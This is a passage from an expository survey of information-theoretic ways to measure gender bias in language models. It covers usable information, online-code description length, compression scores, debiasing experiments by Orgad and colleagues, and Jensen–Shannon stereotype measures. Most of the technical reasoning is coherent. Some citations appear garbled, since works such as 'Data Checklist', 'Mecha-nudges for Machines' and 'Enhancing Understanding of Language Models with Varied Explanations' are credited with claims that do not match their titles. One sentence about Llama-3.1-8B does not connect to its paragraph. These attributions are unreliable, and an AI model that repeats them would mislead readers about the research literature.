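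In a balanced set of biographies that all contain "she" or "he", the text has the full 1 bit of information about the gender label, and so do its representations in RoBERTa and in an untrained network. On WinoBias, the name of the occupation determines its stereotypical gender, so the mutual information is again 1 bit for every model, whether or not the model has learned the stereotype.

Pimentel and colleagues showed how little this leaves for a probe to discover by comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which ignores context, as sources of information about parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT gave the higher estimate in only five. In English, the difference was 0.16 bits out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. In several languages, including Basque and Turkish, BERT's estimate was lower than fastText's, which is impossible for the true quantities under the inequality. BERT's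 representations contained the information, but the probes could not extract all of it with the data they had. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should concentrate on "ease of extraction" and define it rigorously, but did not attempt a definition themselves.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had proposed one such definition only months earlier. It starts with the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it contains practically none for a reader who cannot break the code.

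Their remedy is to specify the predictors in advance. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about gender that remains for this family is the lowest average cost that any member f can achieve:

H_V(Z|h) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[h](Z)

H_V(Z) is the same minimum for predictors that do not see h. (Strictly, both are the greatest lower bound, which a family may approach without reaching.) The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

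I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

The family must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, which ensures the result is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues' theorem concerns this special case, so it remains true but no longer prevents comparing models.

A toy case shows how processing can increase usable information. Suppose that a representation consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1, that all four combinations are equally common, and that the person is a woman exactly when the two numbers differ. No linear probe can do better than assign a probability of 0.5 every time, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. If the next layer computes a third number that is 1 when the first two differ and 0 when they match, a linear probe can predict gender from that number alone, and the usable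 information rises to 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit in both layers. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that such a transformation creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

Usable information can fall as well as rise from one layer to the next. In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) measured how much a passage reduced a model's uncertainty about a question at each layer of Llama 3 and Phi-3 models. They found that this reduction did not steadily increase or decrease with depth. A measurement on the last layer therefore can't replace measurements on the others.

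The amount of information under this definition depends on the predictor family V, which can be as simple as a linear classifier or as large as a complete language model. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all its parameters trainable. In fairness experiments on three datasets, Xu and colleagues trained features that hid a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks. Other families could usually extract more information about the attribute than that family could, so a statement that a representation contains little gender information is incomplete unless it specifies the predictor family.

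Usable information also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the best predictor. Two representations may both allow a perfect linear probe, but finding it may take a hundred labelled biographies for one and ten thousand for the other. Description length accounts for this difference.

### The online code, step by step

Voita and Titov treat probing as a communication problem. A sender and a receiver both have the representations of n texts, but only the sender has the gender labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If the representations make gender easy to predict, most labels take few bits to send.

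The two could share a finished probe, but then the receiver would get the results of its training for free. The online code avoids this by having both sides train the probe during the transmission:

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes. With two genders, that is 1 bit.
2. Both sides train the same probe on this block. They have agreed beforehand on its form, its training procedure and its random seed, so their copies are identical.
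3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to code the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Both sides train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it for the following block. They repeat this until the receiver has every label.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on up to n, the description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | representation, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

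where the sum runs over every label after the first block. A label that the probe predicted with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, one with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.1 costs 3.32 bits. Confident mistakes are expensive. No one actually transmits anything, since the length follows directly from the predicted probabilities.

Take 1,000 labels, half of them women and half men, in four blocks:

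| Labels in block | Labels the probe has trained on | Cost of block (bits) | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 600 | 400 | 90 | 0.15 |

The total is 300 bits. A uniform code for all the labels would take 1,000 bits, so

compression = 1,000 / 300 = 3.33

A probe might learn more slowly from a second representation. The second block then takes 90 bits to encode and the third takes 150, but by the fourth block the probe has caught up, and that block takes 90 bits. The total is 430 bits and the compression is 2.33. Comparing only the final probes would show no difference between the two representations. The code's length is thus closely related to the area under a learning curve, which plots a probe's performance against the number of training examples.

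The total also implicitly includes the bits needed to describe the probe itself. Voita and Titov estimate this part by subtracting from the total the number of bits needed to encode all the labels with a probe trained on the full dataset. If such a probe needed 0.1 bits per label in the first example, 100 of the 300 bits would go to encoding the labels and 200 to learning to predict them.

They also tested a variational code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that do not need to be precise. This requires a special type of probe, whereas the online code works with an ordinary one. The two codes gave similar results in their experiments. Blier and Ollivier had found in 2018 that variational codes often greatly overestimate the length needed, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites this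 result in favour of online coding. Orgad and colleagues used the online code to measure gender information.

### Does the code correct the faults of accuracy?

Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's random tags. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Description length ranked them correctly, at 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. The probe could learn the random tags, but only slowly. Across ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight cases and description length in none.

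Description length also distinguished trained from random layers more clearly than accuracy did. The part-of-speech labels took 192,000 bits with trained ELMo and 294,000 with the partly randomised version, an increase of 53%, while accuracy differed by 2.1 points. However, the error rate also nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.3%, so this result is weaker evidence for the method than the random tags, where accuracy pointed in the wrong direction.

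Description length was also less sensitive to the random seed than accuracy was. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second with one seed and lower accuracy with another, while the two layers' description lengths stayed well apart across five seeds. However, all of these tests concern grammar, and the ten probe designs were all neural networks with one or two hidden layers. The tests therefore do not show that a linear probe and a larger one would rank models in the same order for gender.

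### What a compression score depends on

The ratio is usually the uniform length divided by the online length, as in Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, and in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025). Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, print the reverse. Yet they report values such as 23.08 and read higher values as more gender information, which makes sense only for the usual ratio. Under the printed formula, 23.08 would mean that transmitting a label took about 23 bits with the probe, compared with 1 bit by guessing. In the example above, the inverted ratio would be 0.3.

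The first block limits compression. The sender uses the full code length for the first t₁ labels, before the probe makes any predictions, so compression cannot exceed n/t₁ even if the probe predicts every later label perfectly. The limit in the example is 1,000/100 = 10. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data, which allows scores up to about 1,000. Orgad and colleagues start with 2%, which limits scores to 50. At a score of 25 on their schedule, half of the bits come from the first block.

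The schedule also affects scores far below the limit. If the sender in the example had used the uniform code for the first 200 labels instead of the first 100, the total would have been 200 + 60 + 90 = 350 bits. Compression would have fallen from 3.33 to 2.86 with the same data, representation and type of probe. Scores from studies with different schedules are therefore not comparable.

More data can raise the score in the same way. If the example continued with another 1,000 labels at 0.15 bits each, compression would rise to 4.44 (2,000 labels in 450 bits) because the early blocks, which need more bits per label, would make up a smaller share of the data. If a study instead defines its blocks as percentages of the data, the limit stays the same, but each probe after the first block has more examples to learn from.

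Unequal numbers of women and men inflate the score. If 80% of the labels are "woman", a probe that ignores the representation and always gives "woman" a probability of 0.8 needs only 0.722 bits per label. Its compression would approach 1.39 without any information from the model. Voita and Titov mention a second baseline that accounts for class frequencies. This baseline is fairer for unbalanced data. Mendelson and Belinkov avoid the problem by balancing the labels before they train the probe.

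Compression can also fall below 1, although Mendelson and Belinkov state that it cannot. For example, a probe might always give the gender it predicts a probability of 0.9 but be right only 60% of the time. Over 100 labels, the 60 correct predictions take 9 bits and the 40 wrong ones take 133. The total of 142 bits is more than the 100 that a uniform code needs, even though the probe's accuracy is better than chance. On WinoBias, Orgad and colleagues report compression of 0.83 for an untrained RoBERTa and 0.96 for the pretrained model. Their sorting of the data probably contributes to these low values, since a probe that has memorised the first few occupations can give a high probability to the wrong gender for the next ones.

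Mixed units may also distort some published compression scores. Mendelson and Belinkov studied biases unrelated to gender, such as a model's reliance on words that two sentences share. For a randomly initialised baseline model, they report a probe accuracy of 59.7% and a compression of 1.4. But a well-calibrated probe with that accuracy needs at least 0.81 bits per label, which would limit compression to about 1.24. One possible explanation is that they measured the uniform code in bits and the online code in nats, the equivalent unit for natural logarithms. A probe that had learned nothing would then score 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, instead of 1. Such a mismatch would not change the order of models within a study, but it could also affect the scores of Orgad and colleagues, who used the same implementation.

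Even with matching units and balanced labels, 1 is rarely the right baseline. On the biographies, Orgad and colleagues found that an untrained RoBERTa scored 5.61, higher than the 4.12 scored by the model they had fine-tuned to predict occupations. A score well above 1 can therefore come from a biography's words and the network's architecture, without any pretraining.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar build this comparison into their definition of bias. They call a layer biased if its compression exceeds that of the same layer in a randomly initialised copy by more than a threshold δ. A layer can therefore count as biased because gender is extractable from it, even if gender affects no prediction. Subtracting compressions also gives equal weight to increases that save different numbers of bits. With balanced binary labels, the average description length per label, in bits, is 1 divided by the compression,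 so a rise from 2 to 4 saves 0.25 bits per label, while a rise from 20 to 22 saves less than 0.005. Subtracting description lengths per label instead would put both increases on the same scale.

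## The case that extractable gender information tracks downstream bias

Compression measures how easily a probe can learn to predict gender from a representation. Anyone who plans to deploy an occupation classifier will also want to know whether its decisions depend more on gender when gender is easier to extract.

One reason to expect extractable gender information to track downstream bias is that neural networks often learn shortcuts, features that correlate with the right answer in the training data and are easier to pick up than the features that determine it. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) give the example of the mathematician Mary Somerville. If a model can extract gender from biographies more easily than profession, it may learn to recognise mathematicians partly by the fact that they are men. This shortcut causes few errors in training, because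 few of the mathematicians are women. They cite a 2021 study of grammar by Lovering and colleagues, who found that language models rely on misleading cues when those cues are very extractable. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) cautions that a successful probe shows only a correlation and that the model may not use what the probe finds.

Orgad and colleagues published the founding study for gender in 2022. They compared versions of one model fine-tuned on different data, and asked whether the versions with more extractable gender information also made more biased predictions. Their main model, RoBERTa, is very small by current standards.

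### Five ways to change the training data

To get models with different amounts of bias, Orgad and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data and left the pretraining data alone. They used three methods for occupation prediction:

- Scrubbing deletes first names and explicitly gendered words, such as "she", "husband" and "Mr". Nancy Lee's biography would lose "Nancy" and "She" but keep her work in weight loss surgery.
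- Subsampling discards biographies until every occupation has as many women as men. About 15 of every 100 surgeons in the data are women, so it would keep those 15 and only 15 of the 85 men.
- Oversampling reaches the same balance by repetition. It would keep all 85 men and repeat each woman's biography five or six times.

For coreference resolution, they trained on OntoNotes 5.0, a standard collection of annotated text in which male pronouns outnumber female ones, and tested on WinoBias. They used two methods, separately and together. Anonymisation removes the names of people and other named entities. Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of a sentence with the gender swapped. For example, if a sentence mentions "my sister" and her painting class, the copy mentions "my brother" and his painting class.

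Scrubbing removes signs of gender from the text, but most surgeons in the data are still male. Balancing corrects that imbalance, so "she" stays in the text but no longer helps predict the occupation.

### Training the last layer twice

The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa together with its classification layer on one version of the data, with ten random seeds per version.
2. Measure the bias of the predictions. For occupations there were nine extrinsic metrics: the sum and the correlation of the gaps in true-positive rate, false-positive rate and precision, plus independence, separation and sufficiency. Coreference added a tenth, the difference in F1 between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences.
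3. Freeze the model and measure its compression with a linear probe and the online code. Measure CEAT, the association test that samples contexts from Reddit, on the same model.
4. Keep the model frozen, train a new classification layer on the original data, and repeat the extrinsic measurements.

The last step distinguishes two ways debiasing can work. Fine-tuning may have removed gender information from the representations, in which case a new layer has little to use, even if it is trained on biased data. Or the old layer may have learned not to use the information, in which case the bias should return. Orgad and colleagues call the second outcome superficial debiasing.

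Pretrained RoBERTa had a compression of 10.12 on the biographies and a CEAT effect size of 0.49. The fine-tuned models gave these averages, where "gap correlation" is the correlation between an occupation's true-positive-rate gap and its percentage of women:

| Fine-tuning data | Compression | CEAT | Gap correlation, before retraining | Gap correlation, after | Sufficiency, before | Sufficiency, after |
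|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 9.45 | 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 8.32 | 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 8.37 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 4.93 | 5.24 |

Subsampling looked like the best method only before retraining. It cut the gap correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 with no loss of accuracy, but barely changed compression (3.57 versus 4.12, not a statistically significant difference). When a new classification layer was trained, the gap correlation rose back to 0.70. The summed true-positive-rate gaps fell from 2.39 to 1.60 with subsampling, then rose to 2.16 after retraining. Someone who downloaded the subsampled model as a "debiased" starting point and trained a new layer on ordinary data would have brought back most of the bias.

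Scrubbing reduced bias less at first, but the reduction lasted. Its gap correlation and sufficiency barely changed after retraining, as its low compression would suggest. Oversampling made gender much easier to extract, and after retraining its models had the highest gap correlation and the worst sufficiency of the four.

The main results table and the appendix disagree on sufficiency and separation. For scrubbing after retraining, the main table has a separation of 2.56 and a sufficiency of 0.81, while the appendix has 0.274 and 5.239. The digits differ, so this is not a simple swap of two columns. For subsampling, the main table has a sufficiency of 1.32 and the appendix has 8.370. The version that Orgad and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2022 has the same figures in its main table. The table above uses the appendix because its figures are more plausible. Every other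 separation value for this task is between 0.2 and 0.45, and a sufficiency of 1.32 would mean that retraining restored the bias of the subsampled models on one metric and left it almost unchanged on another.

Downstream bias also depends on the classification layer. In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained new layers on pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning it, so compression was 10.12 in every case. The gap correlation was 0.84 when the layer learned from the original data and 0.16 when it learned from subsampled data. Accuracy was slightly higher with the subsampled data, at 83.1% compared with 82.4%. Identical representations can therefore support a strongly or mildly biased classifier. Compression indicates how much gender information a classification layer could use, but the layer's training data strongly affect how much it actually uses.

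The retraining result is limited as evidence of propagation because the association between men and surgery need not come from pretraining. The new layer trains on data in which most surgeons are men, and it can learn the association there by using the gender information in the representations.

### Why scrubbed biographies still reveal gender

After scrubbing, a probe could still identify gender from the models with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing. To find which words still revealed gender, Orgad and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier to predict it from scrubbed biographies, deleted the ten most predictive words for each gender, and repeated the process. The words that predicted women included "children", "families" and "reading", and those that predicted men included "chief", "software" and "sports". Many of these are proxies for occupations, but word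 use also differed by gender within the same occupation. Among nurses, "midwife" and "providing" predicted women, and "emergency", "forces" and "president" predicted men.

The compression of 1.70 is hard to interpret exactly for two reasons. First, the study doesn't make clear whether the probe was run on scrubbed or complete biographies. If they were scrubbed, part of the fall reflects words missing from the input rather than a change in the model. Second, a well-calibrated probe with 68.8% accuracy on balanced labels needs at least 0.62 bits per label, which would limit compression to about 1.6. The reported 1.70 is slightly above that limit, which is consistent with the suspicion that this implementation divides bits by nats.

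### Compression compared with CEAT

In coreference resolution, extractability and bias moved together more closely:

| Fine-tuning data | Compression | CEAT | F1 difference, before retraining | F1 difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 0.35 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Anonymised | 2.07 | 0.31 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Augmented | 1.50 | 0.27 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Anonymised and augmented | 1.54 | 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

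Counterfactual augmentation lowered compression and removed about two thirds of the F1 difference, and much of the improvement remained after retraining. Anonymisation alone raised compression slightly. Its effect on the F1 difference was not significant before retraining, but afterwards the models trained on anonymised data were significantly more biased than those trained on the original data.

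To compare the two intrinsic measures, Orgad and colleagues fitted a straight line between each of them and each extrinsic metric. They report R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for, which runs from 0 to 1. A selection follows, with the value before retraining on the left of each pair:

| Extrinsic metric | Compression, occupations | Compression, coreference | CEAT, coreference (before only) |
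|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | – | 0.82, 0.71 | 0.25 |
| True-positive-rate gaps, summed | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.82, 0.75 | 0.30 |
| True-positive-rate gaps, correlation | 0.05, 0.30 | 0.22, 0.01 | 0.01 |
| False-positive-rate gaps, summed | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Separation | 0.07, 0.17 | 0.84, 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Sufficiency | 0.20, 0.57 | 0.83, 0.75 | 0.29 |

CEAT did worse in almost every setting. Its R² never exceeded 0.013 for coreference after retraining, or 0.08 for occupation prediction at either stage. Its scores also did not distinguish the scrubbed models from the untreated ones.

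For occupations, however, compression was a weak predictor of bias in the classifiers as first trained. Five of the nine R² values were below 0.07. Most of the nine rose after retraining because the subsampled models, which had made fair predictions while gender remained extractable from their representations, were no longer outliers. The higher values therefore apply when someone reuses the model and trains a new layer on biased data. A company that deploys the classifier without retraining it would learn much less from its compression score.

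The false-positive-rate gaps instead fell from 0.35 to 0.05. Subsampled models had the smallest summed gaps before retraining and the largest afterwards. Oversampled models had by far the most extractable gender information, but their summed gaps after retraining were the second smallest. Orgad and colleagues suggest that other properties of the representations also matter, such as the link between a name and a profession.

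The pattern was weaker in DeBERTa, another masked model on which Orgad and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment. No R² for compression was above 0.09 before retraining, and the highest afterwards was 0.25, for sufficiency. The gap correlations also depended on the source of the percentages of women. When they replaced the training data's percentages with those from US labour statistics, compression was no longer related to the true-positive-rate version, and its relationship with the false-positive version after retraining became negative. They concluded that metrics of this type are less reliable.

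### What the correlations can support

Compression correlates with bias across the forty coreference models (R² = 0.82), but nearly all of this correlation could arise because counterfactual augmentation lowers both quantities. The models came from only four training sets, which form two clusters, one with augmentation and one without. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, R² would still be about 0.79 if the seeds for each training set varied at random around that set's average, with no link between compression and bias within the set.

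The occupation results hold up better under the same calculation. Random scatter around the four averages would give an R² of about 0.35 for sufficiency after retraining, and the reported value is 0.57. This suggests that, among models with the same training data, those with more extractable gender information also tended to recover more bias. The evidence is still weaker than the number of data points implies, because each fine-tuned model appears ten times with differently retrained layers. With only the four averages, the correlation is 0.87, and four points with no underlying relationship would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in eight.

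The comparison with CEAT was also uneven. Orgad and colleagues ran the probe on the same biographies they used to measure the classifier's bias, while the CEAT test compared career and family words with male and female names in Reddit comments. They chose that test because it was the only one of ten that detected bias in pretrained RoBERTa. They concede that compression may have done better because the probing data matched the task data.

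*Choose Your Lenses* supports this explanation. When compression was computed on WinoBias, its R² with occupation bias, as measured by sufficiency, dropped from 0.57 to 0.025, and R² did not exceed 0.03 for any of the nine metrics. Compression, like association tests, therefore predicts bias in a task only when it uses data close to that task. The 2022 comparison changed both the formula and the data, so it doesn't show whether CEAT would have matched compression if its word lists and contexts had been drawn from the biographies.

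The two tasks also use different gender labels. Predicting a profession's stereotypical gender on WinoBias comes close to measuring the bias itself, because a coreference system that links "she" to "secretary" needs this association. A high correlation is therefore less surprising on WinoBias than it would be for biographies, where a good classifier could encode the person's gender without using it.

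Fine-tuning lowered compression on the biographies from 10.12 to 4.12 but raised it on WinoBias from 0.96 to 1.98. With compression at only 0.96, the probe could hardly generalise the stereotype from some professions to others in pretrained RoBERTa. Either the coreference data taught the model the association, or fine-tuning made an association from pretraining easier to extract. Only the second would be propagation from pretraining, and these measurements cannot distinguish the two.

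### Later tests of the link

Much of the later evidence comes from the same researchers. Belinkov co-authored two further studies that measured gender compression alongside bias, and Goldfarb-Tarrant led a third.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, changed the training procedure instead of the data. While BERT learned to predict occupations, a second classifier used its representations to predict whether BERT would classify each biography correctly. The method gives less weight to biographies for which this is easy to predict, on the assumption that BERT is using a shortcut there. Gender compression tended to fall as the reweighting got stronger, although the method uses no gender labels. Sufficiency improved from 1.56 to 1.10, but the true-positive-rate gap, as a root mean square over occupations, barely changed (0.136 to 0.137). A variant that reweights biographies by how easily the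 second classifier can predict gender improved sufficiency to 0.71 and the gap to 0.122, but lowered accuracy by three points.

These results agree with the 2022 study on the direction of the effect, but Mendelson and Belinkov found that their debiasing methods made the unwanted feature more extractable for biases unrelated to gender. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that the difference may arise because the earlier methods modelled the biased feature explicitly. Independent work by Zakizadeh and Pilehvar at least confirms that data-side methods can change compression. Further training of BERT-large with counterfactual augmentation reduced final-layer compression from 23.08 to 11.98.

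A more direct test removes gender information from the finished representations without changing the training data. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, compared several ways of doing this on Bias in Bios. An established method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses from every vector, and repeats. It can miss information that only a non-linear classifier can detect. Their method, IGBP, instead trains a small neural network and moves each vector to the point where the network can no longer distinguish "woman" from "man". For fine-tuned models, they report the following compressions and gaps. The gaps are root mean squares over occupations, in percentage points, and the bits per label are 1 divided by the compression.

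| Model and method | Compression | Bits per label | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no removal | 13.58 | 0.07 | 13.45 |
| BERT, INLP | 6.01 | 0.17 | 12.71 |
| BERT, IGBP | 1.54 | 0.65 | 9.63 |
| RoBERTa, no removal | 17.28 | 0.06 | 14.57 |
| RoBERTa, INLP | 10.42 | 0.10 | 14.18 |
| RoBERTa, IGBP | 1.53 | 0.65 | 10.78 |

Description length tracks the bias far more evenly than compression does. INLP seems to be a counterexample to the link between extractable gender information and bias because it more than halves BERT's compression but lowers the gap by less than one point. However, compression is a ratio that exaggerates changes at the high end of its scale. Measured in bits, INLP increases the description length of gender only slightly, and IGBP increases it much more. The gap falls by about 8 points per additional bit from the original BERT to INLP, and by about 6 from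 INLP to IGBP.

Iskander and colleagues tested four removal methods and an untreated baseline on BERT and RoBERTa, in both frozen and fine-tuned settings. In both RoBERTa settings, ranking the five conditions by compression gives the same order as ranking them by gap, and in each BERT setting only one neighbouring pair is swapped. This supports the link better than the original correlations do, because the model and its training data stay the same within each comparison. Yet most of the gap remains even after the strongest treatment. With IGBP, fine-tuned BERT keeps 72% of its original gap, although the probe can extract little about gender.

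The contrary result concerns dense retrievers, which turn a question and a collection of documents into vectors and return the documents whose vectors best match the question's. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained one retriever from each of 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. This training raised gender compression on the biographies by 9% to 47%, depending on the seed. On a selection of real search questions, retrievers with more extractable gender did better on questions about women or men, but not on gender-neutral ones.

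When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues applied INLP, compression fell to 1.4 and the ranking score on gendered questions dropped by 5 points, while neutral questions were unaffected, so the retrievers had evidently used the gender information. But the performance gap between questions about women and questions about men stayed the same. The researchers attribute this gap to the questions or the documents, for example to poorer articles about women. They had expected the gap to change because of the 2022 study, whose results they say they reproduced with INLP instead of scrubbing. Unlike the occupation classifiers, the retrievers were not trained on labels that correlate with gender, so they had less opportunity to learn gender as a shortcut to the answer.

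## The case for comparing word distributions from corpus to output

Probes need access to a model's vectors, and the retriever experiments showed that what a probe finds there need not explain a gap in performance. Another approach doesn't need the vectors and treats gender bias as a statistical dependence between gender and words. If texts about women and texts about men use different words for reasons unrelated to their subject matter, the words carry information about gender. Researchers can count words in a pretraining corpus, read word probabilities from a pretrained model, and count words again in the text a finished system writes. In principle the same formula applies at all three points, so a rise or fall in its value would show how much bias the model has added or removed.

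### One formula for any pair of distributions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence would often be infinite here, because some words occur in texts about only one gender. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. If P is the distribution of words in texts about women, Q the distribution in texts about men, and M = (P + Q)/2, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

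The result is 0 bits if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no words in common. Swapping P and Q makes no difference.

Take the earlier example of a classifier that labels 80% of women and 20% of men as nurses. With P = (0.8, 0.2), Q = (0.2, 0.8) and M = (0.5, 0.5), the entropies are 0.722, 0.722 and 1 bit, so

JSD(P, Q) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits

This is also the mutual information between prediction and gender in that example. When half the texts are about women, M is the overall distribution of words, so the two formulas are the same.

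Mutual information and the equal-weight Jensen–Shannon divergence differ when the groups are unequal. If only 20% of the texts were about women, with P and Q unchanged, the mutual information would fall to 0.18 bits, while the divergence would stay at 0.278 bits. The divergence is safer for comparing a corpus that rarely mentions women with a model that mentions them often, because with mutual information a change in how often women appear could look like a change in stereotyping.

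The formula also shows how a system can amplify bias without learning anything beyond its corpus. Suppose that a corpus has "nurse" in 60% of sentences about women and 40% of sentences about men, and "surgeon" in the rest. The divergence is 0.029 bits. A model that learns these proportions perfectly but always outputs the most probable word will write "nurse" for every woman and "surgeon" for every man, which raises the divergence to 1 bit. Measurements on generated text therefore depend on the sampling settings as well as the model.

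### A measure for masked models in five languages

*An Information-Theoretic Approach and Dataset for Probing Gender Stereotypes* (Steinborn, Dufter and colleagues, 2022) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure stereotypes in pretrained masked models. Steinborn and colleagues started from the English gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, which often differ only in a pronoun and are therefore hard to translate. Finnish pronouns are gender-neutral, Thai speakers often leave pronouns out, and "He is a pilot" and "She is a pilot" typically become the same sentence in Indonesian. They therefore replaced the pronouns with names, as in "Robert is a pilot" and "Olivia is a pilot", and had translators substitute names that are common for men and women in their own language. They also removed flawed pairs, such as those that used clothing as a sign of gender, which left 212 pairs in English, German, Finnish,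 Indonesian and Thai.

The score is calculated in five steps:

1. Hide a word that both sentences share, such as "pilot".
2. Read the probability p that the model gives to the correct word in each sentence.
3. For each sentence, compute the divergence between the model's distribution and an ideal one that gives the correct word a probability of 1. The probabilities of all other words cancel out, which leaves ½[p log₂ p − (1 + p) log₂(1 + p) + 2].
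4. Take the square root of each divergence, which is called the Jensen–Shannon distance, and subtract the value for the less stereotypical sentence from the value for the more stereotypical one.
5. Repeat this for every shared word, average over the words in each pair, and then average over the pairs.

A negative score means the model predicts the shared words better in the stereotypical sentences. The divergence is in bits, but the final score has no unit because it uses the divergence's square root. The measure compares how far the "Robert" and "Olivia" distributions each are from the correct answer, but never compares the two directly with each other.

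Steinborn and colleagues illustrate the cost of ignoring the size of each preference, as CrowS-Pairs does, with a model that prefers the stereotype with a probability of 0.55. On 200 pairs its expected score is 55 with a standard error of 3.5, which is hard to distinguish from the neutral 50. Their own measure keeps the size of each preference, but it gives some preferences far more weight than others:

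| Probability of the hidden word (less → more stereotypical sentence) | Change in log probability (bits) | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 → 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.054 |
| 0.0005 → 0.001 | 1.00 | −0.001 |
| 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.030 |

A tiny improvement on a near-certain prediction matters far more than doubling a very small probability. This is a problem because language models split many words into pieces. In "Women are terrible at handiwork", multilingual BERT splits the last word into three pieces, each almost trivial to predict from the other two. Steinborn and colleagues suspect that such pieces are the main reason scores for individual pairs are unreliable.

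They tested multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, both trained on text in many languages. The results below give their score multiplied by 1,000, followed by its standard error. Every CrowS-Pairs score has a standard error of 3 points.

| Language | Multilingual BERT, new score | Multilingual BERT, CrowS-Pairs | XLM-RoBERTa, new score | XLM-RoBERTa, CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.05 ± 1 | 57 | −1 ± 2 | 62 |
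| German | −1 ± 2 | 57 | −2 ± 2 | 51 |
| Indonesian | −3 ± 1 | 46 | −4 ± 2 | 51 |
| Thai | −4 ± 2 | 60 | −4 ± 2 | 57 |
| Finnish | −0.2 ± 2 | 44 | −3 ± 2 | 51 |

All ten of the new scores are negative, while two of the CrowS-Pairs scores fall below 50. Steinborn and colleagues conclude that their measure is superior, especially on small datasets. But they reach this conclusion by assuming that the models are stereotyped in every language and preferring the measure that fits this assumption. The two measures are about even on statistical significance. Four of the new scores are at least two standard errors below zero, and five of the CrowS-Pairs scores are at least two standard errors above 50. In English, the CrowS-Pairs scores show a clear preference for stereotypes, but the new scores are indistinguishable from zero.

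More data helped. On the full English CrowS-Pairs, which is not limited to gender, BERT scored −6, RoBERTa −10 and ALBERT −13, each with a standard error of 1. The original CrowS-Pairs measure ranked the three models in the same order. Steinborn and colleagues had also hoped to compare specific stereotypes across languages, such as "doctors are men" in Sweden and Germany, but estimated that this would take a dataset about a hundred times larger than theirs.

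### Gender and words in a corpus

Measuring text directly requires only counting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, make a list of group words, such as "mother" and "him", and a list of trait words, such as "overprotective" and "confident". They count how often each group word g occurs within a few words of each trait word t, convert the counts to probabilities, and compute

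MI = Σ P(g, t) log₂ [P(g, t) / (P(g) P(t))]

The logarithm for a single pair is its pointwise mutual information, which is positive if the two words occur together more often than expected by chance. The sum is the mutual information between group words and trait words, in bits.

The reported figure for RedditBias, a collection of Reddit comments, is 1.02 bits, almost ten times the figure for Wikipedia. "Mother" and "overprotective" form one of the strongest pairs. But the 1.02-bit figure covers religion, race and sexual orientation as well as gender. It could not describe a contrast between women and men alone, because a variable with two values cannot share more than 1 bit of information with another variable.

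The search method also built in much of the association. *RedditBias* (2021) collected comments using queries that combined every term for a minority group with every stereotype on a matching list. A high value therefore mostly confirms that the search worked. It is weak evidence about Reddit as a whole, and even weaker evidence about the corpus of any particular model.

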